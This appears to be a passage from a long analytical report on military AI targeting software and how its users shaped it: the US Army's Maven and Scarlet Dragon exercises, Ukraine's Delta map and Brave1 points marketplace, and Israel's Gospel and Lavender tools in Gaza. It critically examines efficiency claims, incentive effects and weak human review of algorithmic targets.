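The contractor ECS Federal then brought in companies to work on the goals. As the project's integrator, ECS could add or drop subcontractors without the government negotiating a new contract each time. It also ran a secure unclassified network where new companies could start work without first getting access to the Defense Department's own network. Nearly half of the companies Probasco identified had fewer than 500 employees.

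For some tasks, the team hired rival vendors to try different approaches. At various times it had two companies designing the user interface, two supplying cloud computing and several providing image-recognition algorithms. Palantir eventually became the main supplier of the interface and of the software that moves requests between staff. Some people accused Cukor of favouring Palantir, which he disputes, and Manson believes no complaint against him was upheld. She told Hendrix that Cukor had probably always expected Palantir to win, so the competition may have been less open for the interface than for algorithms.

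Engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises and on deployments abroad. At an exercise in June 2023, Probasco's team watched the engineers teach soldiers and marines to use the system and ask which features were helpful or frustrating. The engineers believed this contact helped them improve the system faster. Their work with the troops resembled the near-daily conversations between pilots and engineers that had shaped FalconView.

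The cycles were timed to fit regular military exercises, especially the Scarlet Dragon series. Soldiers practised finding, identifying and locating possible targets, removing those they could not lawfully strike, ranking the rest and assigning them to firing units. They began with simple simulations and worked up to live rounds against practice targets. Another contractor, MORSE Corporation, tested the software throughout. The results helped set the goals for the next cycle.

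Exercises were a much faster way to find a bad workflow than the method the Army had used for DCGS-A, whose fusion tools sat behind a guarded fence until the 2012 field test exposed the problem. If Maven's developers put a tool in the wrong place, an artillery officer could tell them at the next exercise and might try a new version three months later.

Flexible goals make failure harder to identify because they set no fixed standard. Because DCGS-A had a numerical reliability requirement, DOT&E could report that it broke down far more often than allowed. Maven's exercises tested the software with real users, but the organisations running them also wanted it to succeed, and engineers were there to help when a soldier got stuck. Probasco's study includes no accuracy figures from MORSE's tests. A 2022 report by the Pentagon's inspector general found that the Maven team had managed its contracts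 successfully and recommended better documentation, but it did not assess the algorithms' accuracy.

Some companies started work before signing contracts, spent their own research money or took part at a loss, because they considered the work important or wanted to solve the technical problems. This helped the corps move quickly, but start-ups may not have been able to afford it. The corps was therefore choosing among vendors that could wait to be paid, which did not necessarily include the best available.

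### Bad weather and the off switch

At first, many soldiers doubted that AI would help with artillery, and one told Bloomberg that it didn't work. Most became less sceptical with experience, but they still watched for mistakes. When soldiers noticed that one algorithm had become less accurate as the weather changed, they contacted the developers, even though it was still usable. The developers quickly improved it for different conditions. In other cases, operators disabled algorithms when they saw accuracy decline.

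These episodes are good evidence that the soldiers had some control over the tool as well as over individual decisions. They could switch off an algorithm because the system let users choose which algorithms processed the data, and they could get one repaired because they had direct access to its developers.

But operators can only switch off a failing algorithm if they notice the failure. Tanks that an algorithm misses in the snow produce no alerts to check, and neither do launchers that score below a high threshold. To find them, an analyst would have to search some images without the algorithm, or compare its detections with another source, such as intercepted radio signals. Probasco doesn't report how far accuracy had fallen before the soldiers acted, or whether they were checking for missed targets.

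A much harsher change came in 2022, when the corps sent people to Europe to help US European Command support Ukraine. Bateman and Manson say the algorithms were not ready for the snow or tanks there. The Americans gathered more satellite images and called companies such as Microsoft and Amazon to get the algorithms retrained overnight. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that some models' success rates had earlier dropped from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people looked different against the green jungle. The review doesn't define success, but a drop that large would make a useful model distract its users instead of helping them.

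By May 2022 the corps was regularly sending the Ukrainians the locations of possible Russian targets, which it called "points of interest". According to Kraus, it shared 70 on some days with Maven's help, and 267 on its busiest day. This achievement owed much to the speed of the repairs, but overnight retraining leaves little time to check whether a model that has improved at identifying tanks in snow has become worse at something else.

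### Did 20 people really do the work of 2,000?

The best-known claim about Maven is that it let the corps match the most efficient targeting cell in US military history with far fewer people. Probasco writes that roughly 20 people in the corps's cell equalled the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. The Iraq cell handled time-critical targets, which a force must hit quickly before they move or do harm.

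The study doesn't define performance. It could be the time from detecting a target to firing at it, the number of targets handled in a day, or something else. If both cells took ten minutes to process a target, but the large one handled 50 at once and the small one handled two, they would be equally fast on each target, but the large cell would process 25 times as many. Without the measure and the figures for both cells, nobody outside the project can tell whether Maven made each person 100 times as productive.

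The two headcounts may not cover the same jobs either. The 20 people used software that engineers at many companies had built and were still maintaining, and they relied on other organisations for satellite images. If the figure of 2,000 includes people who collected and processed information, a fair comparison would add those engineers and suppliers to Maven's count. The 2003 cell also worked during an invasion, against real enemies who were trying to hide, while the corps got its result in a programme of exercises.

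Some of the saving probably had little to do with AI. Sending a request electronically instead of retyping it saves labour even if a person finds every target. Communications and satellites also improved in the two decades after 2003. The published account does not describe a trial in which two similar cells ran the same exercise, both with Maven's shared map and messaging but only one with image recognition. Such a trial could have measured what the algorithms contributed.

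The claim is still plausible in a weaker form. A small staff with good software can very likely do targeting work that used to take many more people, which matters to a corps that has to deploy within days. A small cell is also easier to move and hide. But if operators switch off a failing algorithm, 20 people cannot search all the images by hand, so they have to examine fewer areas or keep using software they distrust.

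The efficiency score also doesn't measure whether the targets were correct. A cell that stops checking for nearby civilians will process more targets per person and so score higher. The Modern War Institute (2026) points out that algorithms can recognise objects on a larger scale than people can, but not necessarily more accurately. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, writes that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI, including Maven, remain untested and that risks to civilians remain unaddressed. An exercise could test some of this by hiding ambulances, buses and friendly vehicles among the practice targets and counting how many the cell chose to hit.

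### A thousand decisions an hour

Army leaders hoped that Maven would help firing units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour. These include decisions to dismiss a target, so the aim is not 1,000 strikes. Probasco doesn't say how anyone would judge the quality of the decisions or how many people would share the work, though that number greatly affects how long each person has to think.

| People sharing 1,000 decisions an hour | Time for each decision |
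|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 seconds |
| 5 | 18 seconds |
| 20 | 72 seconds |
| 200 | 12 minutes |

The table assumes that one person handles each decision and does nothing else. If two people have to look at every target, each has half as long. Some members of a cell of 20 would also have to talk to aircraft, watch for friendly troops or assess damage, so 72 seconds is the most time a cell of that size could have for each decision. If a single officer had to approve all 1,000, she would have time to read little more than a label for each.

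An average can exaggerate the problem, because some decisions are easy. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 are obvious false alarms that an officer can dismiss in two seconds each, which takes half an hour of one person's time. A cell of 20 then has almost 12 minutes of one person's time for each of the other 100. The aim looks much more reasonable, provided the easy cases really are easy and nobody dismisses a dangerous target by mistake.

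The number of mistakes also rises with the pace, even if people remain equally careful. If 2% of decisions are wrong, a staff that makes 50 decisions an hour makes one mistake an hour, and a staff that makes 1,000 makes 20. If having less time for each decision raises the error rate to 4%, the faster staff makes 40. Somebody has to notice and correct those mistakes during the same hour.

On its busiest day in 2022, the corps passed on 267 points of interest, or about 11 an hour, not counting those it dismissed. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now runs the Maven program, later told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding language models had raised it to 5,000, or about 208 an hour. The official's figures describe capacity and don't show how many of the targets were correct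 or worth hitting.

### How much weight CSET's study can bear

Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and attended one development exercise. The interviewees were well placed to explain how the cycles worked, but they had less reason to dwell on failures, since many had built their reputations or businesses on the project.

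The study came out of a formal agreement between CSET, the corps and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. The corps shared data and gave the researchers access to training events, and O'Callaghan sat for multiple interviews. According to Kraus, the same laboratory was one of the organisations that worked with Cukor from 2018 to create a display for Maven. Because of these ties, someone outside the partnership needs to check the headline comparison with 2003. The ties don't make the findings false, and researchers could hardly have seen inside a classified project without cooperation from the people running it.

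CSET chose Maven as a success story to answer the many complaints about Pentagon buying. A study of one success can show that short cycles and embedded engineers are compatible with a good result, but not that they cause one. Other projects may have had a determined colonel, flexible contracts and embedded engineers and still failed. Probasco's explanation is more convincing where it shows how a change came about, as when soldiers reported a weather problem and got a better algorithm, than where it draws general lessons about leadership.

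One of those lessons is that the military needs "trilingual" officers, who understand operations, technology and contracting. O'Callaghan and Cukor both understood all three, which probably saved them months of explaining and waiting. Other units may not find the method easy to copy, because an ordinary artillery officer may see exactly what is wrong with a screen but not know which contract would pay for changing it.

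### Scarlet Dragon in 2026

Scarlet Dragon started in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps's headquarters and now takes place about three times a year. It still has few fixed requirements. Chief Warrant Officer Sean Benson had no list of products to deliver before an exercise in December 2025, in which rocket crews received targets through Maven. He said that "if you have an idea and it sticks", the corps would try it, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*.

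The spring 2026 exercise tested whether the corps could combine commercial data with its existing military sources. Soldiers tried different connections until they found the most reliable ones. They also discovered problems moving data to and from TITAN, a new Army ground station for intelligence, according to Breaking Defense's *Army’s Scarlet Dragon exercise adds commercial data to battlefield data flows* (2026). A clear benefit of the corps's approach is that exercises can expose such problems before operators encounter them in a war.

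Major Brandon Rose, a planner at the corps, said that supply reports could be 18 to 24 hours old and inaccurate by the time they reached his level. Old or inaccurate data limits what a faster decision tool can do. If a battery fired most of its rockets yesterday, a commander may assign it a target in seconds and then learn that it has none left. The corps was looking at letting small units enter data through encrypted devices, which would help more than a faster algorithm at headquarters.

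By September 2026 the exercise had moved some distance from its original purpose of finding targets for artillery. *XVIII Airborne Corps tests counter-UAS tech with industry partners* (Hocson, 2026) reports that more than 50 companies joined an August planning conference, where the corps examined how their sensors and software worked alone and together. The main event, from 8 to 17 September, focused on detecting drones, including swarms. The corps plans two more events in 2027, according to *Scarlet Dragon 26.3* (Biesecker).

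Biesecker reports in *Col. Rob Kinney, Chief of Fires, XVIII Airborne Corps, Discusses Scarlet Dragon* that the September exercise covered three of the corps commander's five priorities for innovation, and that companies worked on gaps the corps had identified. This arrangement gives the corps far more control over its tools than a brigade had over DCGS-A. A sergeant can report a bad feature and perhaps switch it off, but most of the control belongs to the commander and senior staff, who decide which problem the next exercise will address.

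### Whose needs did the corps represent?

The 18th Airborne Corps is an unusual customer. It specialises in deploying at short notice and sent troops to Europe within 48 hours of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It commands several of the Army's best-known divisions, including the 82nd and 101st Airborne. A small, fast targeting cell that can work with satellite images suits it well. Intelligence analysts who spend weeks working out how an enemy group is organised have different needs, and the artillery project took money from plans meant for them.

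Other units can use much of what the corps developed, since artillery staffs everywhere have to find targets, get approval and assess damage. Soldiers have also adapted the system themselves, as the 82nd's maintenance officer did by building readiness tools on it. But the corps's soldiers learned to use Maven while developers were still changing it, so they know why a feature exists and when it tends to fail. A unit that receives the finished product has to learn this through training.

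According to Federal News Network's *Scarlet Dragon exercises, Maven Smart System paving the way for AI adoption*, the Pentagon announced in 2024 that thousands of people around the world would get Maven under a contract worth up to $480 million. NATO began using its own version in 2025, and a Pentagon directive expanded Maven's use again in 2026. Most of the new users will not have an engineer beside them or a colonel who can set the developers' next goal. If an algorithm performs badly in snow, they will need a quick way to report it, a named person who has to respond, and permission to switch it off in the meantime.

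## Ukraine's Delta system and purchasing by front-line units

The soldiers who influenced Maven had engineers beside them, which is hard to arrange for a whole army. Ukraine has tried other ways of giving users a say during a full-scale war. Volunteers created its main battlefield software, Delta, and soldiers can still send suggestions to its developers. Drone units earn points for confirmed strikes, and since August 2025 they have been able to spend those points in an online shop, the Brave1 Market.

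### What a commander sees on the map

Delta is a digital map that runs on laptops, tablets and phones. A commander can filter it to show, for example, only the enemy artillery in her sector, or add layers for trenches, jammers and friendly drones. Each symbol comes with a classification, an image and a source, so she can ask whoever reported it for details, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's long-running plan to connect the data of all its forces.)

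Delta keeps old data on targets. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times report (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), describes a demonstration in which an officer clicked on a Russian howitzer and saw when it was first spotted, which units had attacked it and how often. This history makes the next crew less likely to waste a drone on a target that has already been destroyed.

Soldiers add many of the symbols on Delta's map by hand. The system also takes in satellite images, radio intercepts, tips that civilians send through chatbots, and drone video, which arrives through a module called Vezha. James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with the command that supports Ukraine, describes the process for the Modern War Institute. An operator picks perhaps thirty live feeds from a much larger pool. Avengers, the defence ministry's image-recognition software, flags a probable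 vehicle in one of them. The operator looks at it, decides what it is and publishes it to the map, where nearby units with permission can see it. The commander responsible for that area can often attack without asking a higher headquarters.

In this process a person checks each detection before other units act on it. The ministry says Avengers identifies 70% of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes, taking about 2.2 seconds for each. Somebody has to be watching the right feed to find the other 30%, and the figures don't show how often Avengers flags a civilian lorry as an enemy vehicle.

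A battalion chief of staff told Méheut and Konovalova that the time between a position being reported and the first artillery rounds had fallen from at least 20 minutes to three to five. This is one officer's estimate, and software accounts for only part of the change. Andreasen attributes much of Ukraine's speed to letting low-level commanders decide for themselves.

### From volunteers to the defence ministry

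In 2014 a volunteer group called Aerorozvidka was flying reconnaissance drones against Russian-backed forces in eastern Ukraine. The drones found targets, but reports reached the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and the targets had often gone by then. The group made a shared map to solve its own problem, which fits von Hippel's theory of user innovation. CEPA, a Washington policy institute, dates the early version to 2015, while CSIS dates it to 2016. Yaroslav Honchar, one of the founders, says NATO paid for the work but the Ukrainian army largely resisted the software for years and kept its paper maps.

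Some members of Aerorozvidka joined the armed forces in 2016 and developed Delta in a unit called A2724. After the unit was disbanded, their work continued in an innovation centre that the defence ministry opened in 2021, according to Scroll.media's *DELTA Officially Adopted by All Defense Forces*. CSIS says Delta was formally transferred from Aerorozvidka to the ministry in 2023.

Russia's invasion in 2022 overcame much of the army's resistance to Delta. Honchar, working at a headquarters in nearly encircled Kyiv, used the system to combine civilians' tips with other intelligence and find weak points in the Russian columns. The Japan Times (2022) reported that the military sent Delta to the southern front that summer, despite having little experience of using it in battle.

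The government adopted Delta for all its defence forces in August 2024, and a year later the defence minister ordered its use at every level. By December 2025 it had more than 200,000 registered users, half of whom had joined that year, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Ministry* (2025). Asharq Al-Awsat's *«دلتا»... «العين الرقمية» لأوكرانيا في حربها التكنولوجية مع روسيا* cites later Le Monde figures of about 250,000 registered users and a development team of at least 500, up from about 20 before 2022. Registered users don't necessarily use Delta every day, and Janes reported after the 2025 order that Kropyva, a rival map popular with artillery units, was still in use.

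### Who can change Delta

Soldiers can send Delta's developers suggestions at any hour. The ministry also surveys them through Army+, a phone app that has replaced much of their paperwork. About 10,000 soldiers answered questions about combat software, according to 112.ua, and the developers improved Delta's secure chat after users pointed out its faults.

Other changes began with problems at the front. Drone crews were jamming each other and flying overlapping missions, so the developers made Mission Control, a shared timetable for flights. A territorial defence battalion built the first version of Vezha, and the ministry's centre later improved it and connected it to Delta. The US Navy never found a way to do the same for Quiver, a database its officers had built themselves.

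Delta's lead developer, Artem Martynenko, counted more than 30 releases in 2022, or about one every 12 days. Maven's cycles took about 90 days, though they included exercises and testing. A team of 20 working in an emergency could also take risks that would be unwise now, when a bad update could disrupt the whole force.

It remains unclear who can refuse a feature. The ministry's centre owns, develops and maintains Delta, and a survey lets soldiers give their views but not block features. Soldiers can choose which feeds to watch and which areas trigger an alert, and whoever provides a video stream decides who may see it. Until recently a unit could also choose to use Kropyva or paper instead. That has become harder since the 2025 order, and in early 2026 Mission Control replaced two of the paper forms units used to report drone flights, according to Censor.NET's *Over 6,600 enemy targets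 hit daily in DELTA combat system*.

Some of the newest features come from the ministry and NATO rather than from front-line units. The ministry's AI centre has developed SPECTR, a chat assistant that answers questions using data from Delta, and in August 2026 it said commanders would soon test it for planning attacks. NATO Allied Command Transformation is adding its own AI model to Delta. SPECTR will need closer testing than map symbols do, because a commander can check a reported howitzer against its photograph but has no such simple way to check advice about where to attack.

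### How a strike pays for a drone

Ukraine's older procurement system collects each unit's annual needs on spreadsheets and passes them up to the General Staff. Drones may be out of date by the time they arrive. To speed things up, the government gave nearly 700 units money to buy equipment themselves. CSIS's *How and Why Ukraine’s Military Is Going Digital* found that this was faster, but that units tended to buy from makers they already knew and that the ministry couldn't see which products worked.

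The points scheme, officially the Army of Drones Bonus, began in 2024. A unit must submit at least two videos of each strike it claims. Once officials confirm the strike in Delta, the unit receives points and can choose equipment on the Brave1 Market, which the government's defence technology agency runs. A state system called DOT-Chain Defence handles payment and delivery. The first order reached the front in six days, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine’s Brave1 Market*.

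The point values are now secret, but some became public in 2025. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister in charge, wrote that an infantryman was worth 12 points. DroneXL (2025) reported values of 8 points for a tank and 25 for a drone pilot.

Two other figures give a rough conversion from points to drones. Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026) puts the value of the National Guard's 1.7 million points at $195 million, or about $115 a point. CSIS's sums imply a price of about $480 for an FPV drone, a small aircraft its pilot steers through an onboard camera.

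| Confirmed strike | Points | Approximate value | FPV drones it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infantryman | 12 | $1,380 | 2.9 |
| Drone pilot | 25 | $2,875 | 6.0 |
| Tank | 8 | $920 | 1.9 |

These sums combine prices and point values from different months, so they show only the scale of the reward. A crew that uses fewer than about three drones for each infantryman it hits earns back more drones than it uses.

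By June 2026, more than 400 units had ordered over 500,000 drones, and their orders for all kinds of equipment totalled more than 33 billion hryvnias, according to *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market* from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence.

### Can units buy software with their points?

Units can buy some software. The shop started with drones and jamming equipment and later added ground robots. In 2026 it added components, including software, according to Censor.NET's *Army of Drones.Bonus*. But software sold as part of a drone is more likely to help the drone fly or follow a target than to help a staff compare plans. The state supplies Delta itself, so a brigade that dislikes its map can't use points to put competitive pressure on the ministry's developers.

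The scheme therefore mainly lets units buy the machines that supply Delta with video and attack the targets on its map. This still gives them real control over a tool, because a unit whose drones keep losing their signal can buy from another maker next month. The brigades that wanted to replace DCGS-A, by contrast, had to ask headquarters for permission.

A unit can buy only the products that somebody offers. In August 2026 the shop opened custom orders for drones made to a unit's needs (Черненко, 2026, *На Brave1 Market запустили кастомні замовлення дронів під потреби військових*). This lets units help write the requirement as well as choose a product. But the points belong to the unit, so a drone pilot still has to persuade whoever places its orders.

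### What the points encourage

The ministry influences what crews attack by setting the value of each target. At the 2025 values, a crew that could hit either an infantryman or a tank would earn 50% more for hitting the infantryman. A commander can still order the crew to attack the tank, but the unit will get fewer drones as a result.

Officials regard this influence as a benefit. In autumn 2025 they doubled the points for killing or gravely wounding a soldier. Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, said battlefield conditions had made the change necessary, because Russia had pulled its vehicles back and was sending small groups of infantry forward instead. By changing the point values, officials can respond to new Russian tactics much faster than they could with a new procurement plan. But the same values apply along a front of more than 1,000 kilometres, and a value that suits most of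 it may be wrong for a brigade facing tanks.

Crews may also neglect useful work that earns no points. A crew that watches a road all night, for example, may prevent an ambush without hitting anything. Officials have responded by extending the scheme to reconnaissance, supply and evacuation missions, according to Censor.NET's *Through Brave1 Market, military ordered over 500 thousand drones for combat points*. In January 2026 the ministry also planned to vary the points with distance, to encourage strikes on supply lines and drone crews farther behind the front, as hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage* reported. Each extension fills a gap, but officials must then decide how many points another task should earn.

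Points also affect what units report. Requiring video makes it harder to invent a strike, but crews have more reason to film and upload what earns points than to record anything else. Confirmed drone strikes in Delta rose from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June. Some of that increase may come from better record-keeping, because Mission Control was replacing paper and the scheme was expanding during the same months. The ministry also uses the strike videos to train AI models, so the models may get fewer examples of targets that earn few points.

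Similar doubts apply to claims that the scheme makes units deadlier. According to the abstract of *War Games*, a TIME report (Shuster, 2025), the scheme reportedly doubled drone units' kill count. But the number of drones was growing, Russia was sending more infantry forward on foot, and the seasons change how much cover soldiers have. Nobody has separated the effect of the points from these other causes.

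### Who gets left behind

Suppose two units each start with 100 FPV drones and attack only infantry. The first is skilled and needs two drones for each confirmed hit. It makes 50 hits and earns 600 points, enough to buy about 144 drones. The second needs five drones for each hit, because its crews are new or the jamming is worse. It makes 20 hits and earns 240 points, enough to buy about 58. After one round, the first unit has two and a half times as many drones as the second.

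This may be a sensible use of scarce drones if skill explains the difference, but it is a poor one if the second unit is holding a harder or more important part of the front. The ministry's top ten for 2025 consisted mostly of specialised drone units and special services, with a battalion from an ordinary mechanised brigade in tenth place. The drone units and special services may well be the best, but they also tend to start with more equipment and more trained pilots.

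Fedorov replies that the equipment units get with points is on top of what the state supplies centrally. He also said in April 2026 that about 95% of drone units had joined, according to Censor.NET's *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered*. The first reply is good if the central supply covers every unit's basic needs. The high participation rate is a weaker reply, because a unit can join and still earn very few points.

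Units that choose their own purchases may neglect equipment that serves everybody. Suppose a better way of sharing data between drones and Delta costs 10,000 points and would be worth 100 points to each of 400 units. The total benefit would be 40,000 points, but no single unit would pay 10,000 points for a benefit of 100. CSIS found signs of this neglect when units bought with their own budgets. The public version of the government's marketplace listed more than 550 types of unmanned system, and many did not connect to shared software such as Delta.

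Ukraine has dealt with part of this by paying for Delta centrally, with help from allies. Fedorov also says that the orders show the state which technologies work best, so it can buy more of them. That helps with popular drones, but orders can't reveal demand for a shared radio network if no unit has a reason to order one.

### How much of this needs a war

Ukraine's army resisted Delta before 2022, even though the country was already at war in the Donbas and had volunteers and programmers. The threat to Kyiv changed commanders' minds more than eight years of demonstrations had. The threat also led them to accept risks that a peacetime army might refuse, such as keeping battlefield data on commercial servers abroad and letting soldiers use military apps on their own phones.

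Ukraine has since tightened some of its rules. It has an encrypted system for managing apps on soldiers' phones, and an independent audit found that Delta still met security standards after Vezha and Avengers were added. CSIS reports that the ministry's bureaucracy makes it harder to hire software engineers, but that innovation is still faster than when Aerorozvidka ran Delta alone. Urgency and money may therefore matter more to the speed of innovation than a complete absence of rules.

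The civilian technology sector would be harder for another country to copy quickly. Hundreds of private makers supply the market, and one assault brigade's drone unit recruits people who did similar work in technology firms, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes. The drones are also cheap and soon used up, so a unit that chooses badly can choose again within weeks, which a squadron buying fighter jets could not do.

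Allies can adopt Delta without the points system. In a 2025 exercise in Estonia, ten Ukrainian specialists working with Estonian units used Delta to help disable two battalions in a day of simulated attacks, according to CEPA. The specialists brought years of combat experience as well as the software. Andreasen wants the US Army to license Delta, but also to train with stale data, decoys and broken connections, and to decide in advance which local commanders have the authority to attack.

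In November 2026 Germany signed a letter of intent to become the first partner with access to Delta. Germany will be able to adapt the system and help develop new features, according to UA.News' *Ukraine will grant Germany access to the DELTA digital combat system*. German users could report faults and ask for changes much as Ukrainians do. A German version of the points scheme would have to reward results in exercises, where the organisers decide which targets appear and what counts as a hit.

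## Israel's target-recommendation systems in Gaza

Ukraine's Delta mostly helps units attack what somebody has already spotted. In Gaza, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used software at an earlier stage, to work out who or what might be a target. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other physical objects. According to press reports that the IDF disputes, Lavender scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Israeli military intelligence built both tools for its own analysts, but some of those analysts say they had almost no part in deciding whether a name on Lavender's list was right.

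The war followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, in which militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted 240. By December 2024, Gaza's health ministry had counted 45,000 dead there. The ministry does not separate civilians from fighters, and the IDF disputes its data.

Most of what outsiders know about the tools comes from anonymous Israeli officers. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published with its sister publication Local Call in November 2023, covered the Gospel. Its *‘Lavender’* (2024), published the following April, was based on six intelligence officers who had served in the war. +972 shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, as Fortune (2024) noted, so the Guardian's report on Lavender is not independent confirmation. The Washington Post's *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024) drew on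 documents and more than a dozen people, some of whom may also have spoken to +972. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, cautions that nobody can fully check the claims unless the IDF opens its systems.

### What the two tools do

The IDF keeps a "target bank", a list of precise locations it may want to strike. Filling it by hand was slow because analysts had to confirm each entry with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date. The Gospel combines the results of hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks. One algorithm looks for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging above buried rockets. A former officer told The Washington Post that such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes.

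Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts had produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza before the Gospel was introduced, and that the Gospel produced 100 a day. On 2 November 2023 the IDF announced that the system had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. At Kohavi's rate, it would have suggested about 2,700 in the first 27 days of the war. Either it was running much faster or most of the 12,000 came from the IDF's existing list of targets, so the announcement is not a reliable measure of how many targets the software found.

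Lavender reportedly learns from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gives nearly every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant can raise the score, as can frequently changing phones or addresses. +972 Magazine reports that the software marked as many as 37,000 people. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person came home, and the air force then bombed the house.

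The IDF describes much more modest tools. It told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the army uses no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. In a longer account (IDF, 2024), the army accepts that the Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to research, but says neither the Gospel nor Lavender can be the only basis for a target.

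The army's denial that it uses software to predict who is a militant is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that +972 obtained on video. In it, the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system that rated people by their resemblance to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He said the army had used it in May 2021. Even if he meant a tool other than Lavender, the army had evidently used software of the kind it later denied using.

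### Who built them

Unit 8200 was experimenting with data science well before 2020. Its leaders considered hiring companies such as Palantir but decided to write their own software. Yossi Sariel, who took command of the unit in February 2021, championed the Gospel. He had written a book under a pen name, *The Human-Machine Team*, which argued that people were a "bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets.

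The main users worked near the programmers. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* describes a targeting directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts, which the IDF created to build up its target bank before a war. Sariel's reorganisation put what commanders called "AI factories" in a targets centre at Nevatim air base. The analysts belonged to the same intelligence service as the programmers, whereas a US Army brigade that disliked DCGS-A had to petition the Pentagon.

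Analysts shaped the software at least indirectly, because its developers wanted it to imitate a targeting officer's work. The data science team influenced it more directly through the training data. A source who worked with the team told +972 that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in that data. He objected that this would teach the software to pick out people who communicate like civilians.

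Who counts as an operative is partly a legal question. The IDF's rules allow strikes on members of an organised armed group and on people who take a direct part in fighting, which a civil defence worker ordinarily does not. Military lawyers had to validate each target before it entered the target bank. An officer told +972 that the army's international law department gave unusually sweeping approval for civilian deaths in this war. These decisions concerned the use of the tools. It remains unclear whether a lawyer ever reviewed the training data, in which the programmers had already decided who counted as an operative.

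### Engineers and Arabic specialists

People in Unit 8200 disagreed sharply over who should work there. Three people told The Washington Post that under Sariel and other leaders the unit cut Arabic specialists, removed several commanders it considered resistant to AI, and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. One of the three said that by October 2023, 60% of its staff had engineering or technical jobs, twice as many as a decade earlier. Sariel had predicted in his book that technology could replace 80% of foreign-language intelligence analysts within five years. Former commanders met to discuss what some saw as a "religious attitude" towards AI.

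The critics had some evidence that the tools were inaccurate. An internal audit found that Arabic-processing software misunderstood important slang. Hamas members often used the Arabic word for watermelon to mean a bomb, for example, and the software could not tell those conversations from ones about fruit. Another audit found a language tool less accurate than a human officer. But the unit was intercepting far more calls than its linguists could listen to, so a fair test would also count the useful calls that the software found and the linguists would have missed.

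The reports that reached senior leaders did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from a human analyst's, so even a commander who knew that the software struggled with slang could not tell which reports to doubt. Labelling the findings would have been an easy remedy if the staff who prepared the reports knew which ones came from an algorithm, but one former official was not sure that they did.

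Two former senior leaders also blame the emphasis on technology for Israel being caught by surprise on 7 October. Low-level analysts could once take warnings straight to top commanders. Before the attack, an experienced analyst had found Hamas's plans for breaking into Israel but could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. Because she had found the plans, the episode is better evidence that analysts had lost influence than that the algorithms were inaccurate. Sariel, who declined to comment, said in September 2024 that he planned to step down.

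### From a score to an approved strike

Under the official procedure, an analyst independently examines the evidence for each target that either tool suggests. An authorised intelligence officer then approves the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The officers who spoke to reporters describe a much less thorough process for suspected junior members of armed groups.

| | Rules the IDF states | +972 Magazine's sources | The Washington Post's sources |
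|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a Lavender result | A lead for research, never the sole basis | In effect an order, from about two weeks into the war | A prediction needing two pieces of human-derived intelligence, cut to one when the war began |
| The analyst's check | An independent examination of the evidence | About 20 seconds, to confirm that the person was male | From three minutes to five hours; in some cases no corroboration |
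| Expected civilian deaths | A separate assessment for every strike | A fixed limit of 15 or 20 for each junior suspect, which later changed | A limit well above earlier practice |

According to +972, the army approved the wide use of Lavender after intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. After that, officers no longer had to look at the raw intelligence or ask why the software had chosen someone. A senior officer, whom +972 calls B., checked dozens of names a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human" and only formally approved the software's choices.

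The check consisted mainly of listening to whether the voice was a man's or a woman's. Because the armed groups have no women in their ranks, a woman's voice meant that the software had probably made a mistake. But the check would miss cases where a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, and B. said these caused most of Lavender's mistakes.

The score needed for a strike also changed. B. said that on days when his team ran out of targets, it attacked at a lower threshold because superiors were shouting for more. The published accounts do not identify who had the authority to change the threshold. Lowering it includes more wrong cases, as in the invented example of the missile launchers, and B. said the system at times listed police officers and civil defence workers as targets.

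Some estimates of civilian deaths also used a threshold. A soldier told the Post that his unit had to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza by counting the phones connected to a nearby mast and dividing by the number of people thought to live in the district. If the result was 25% or less, the screen turned green and the building could go to a commander for a decision. A block of flats that normally housed 40 people could therefore be marked green with ten still inside. The count also missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had died.

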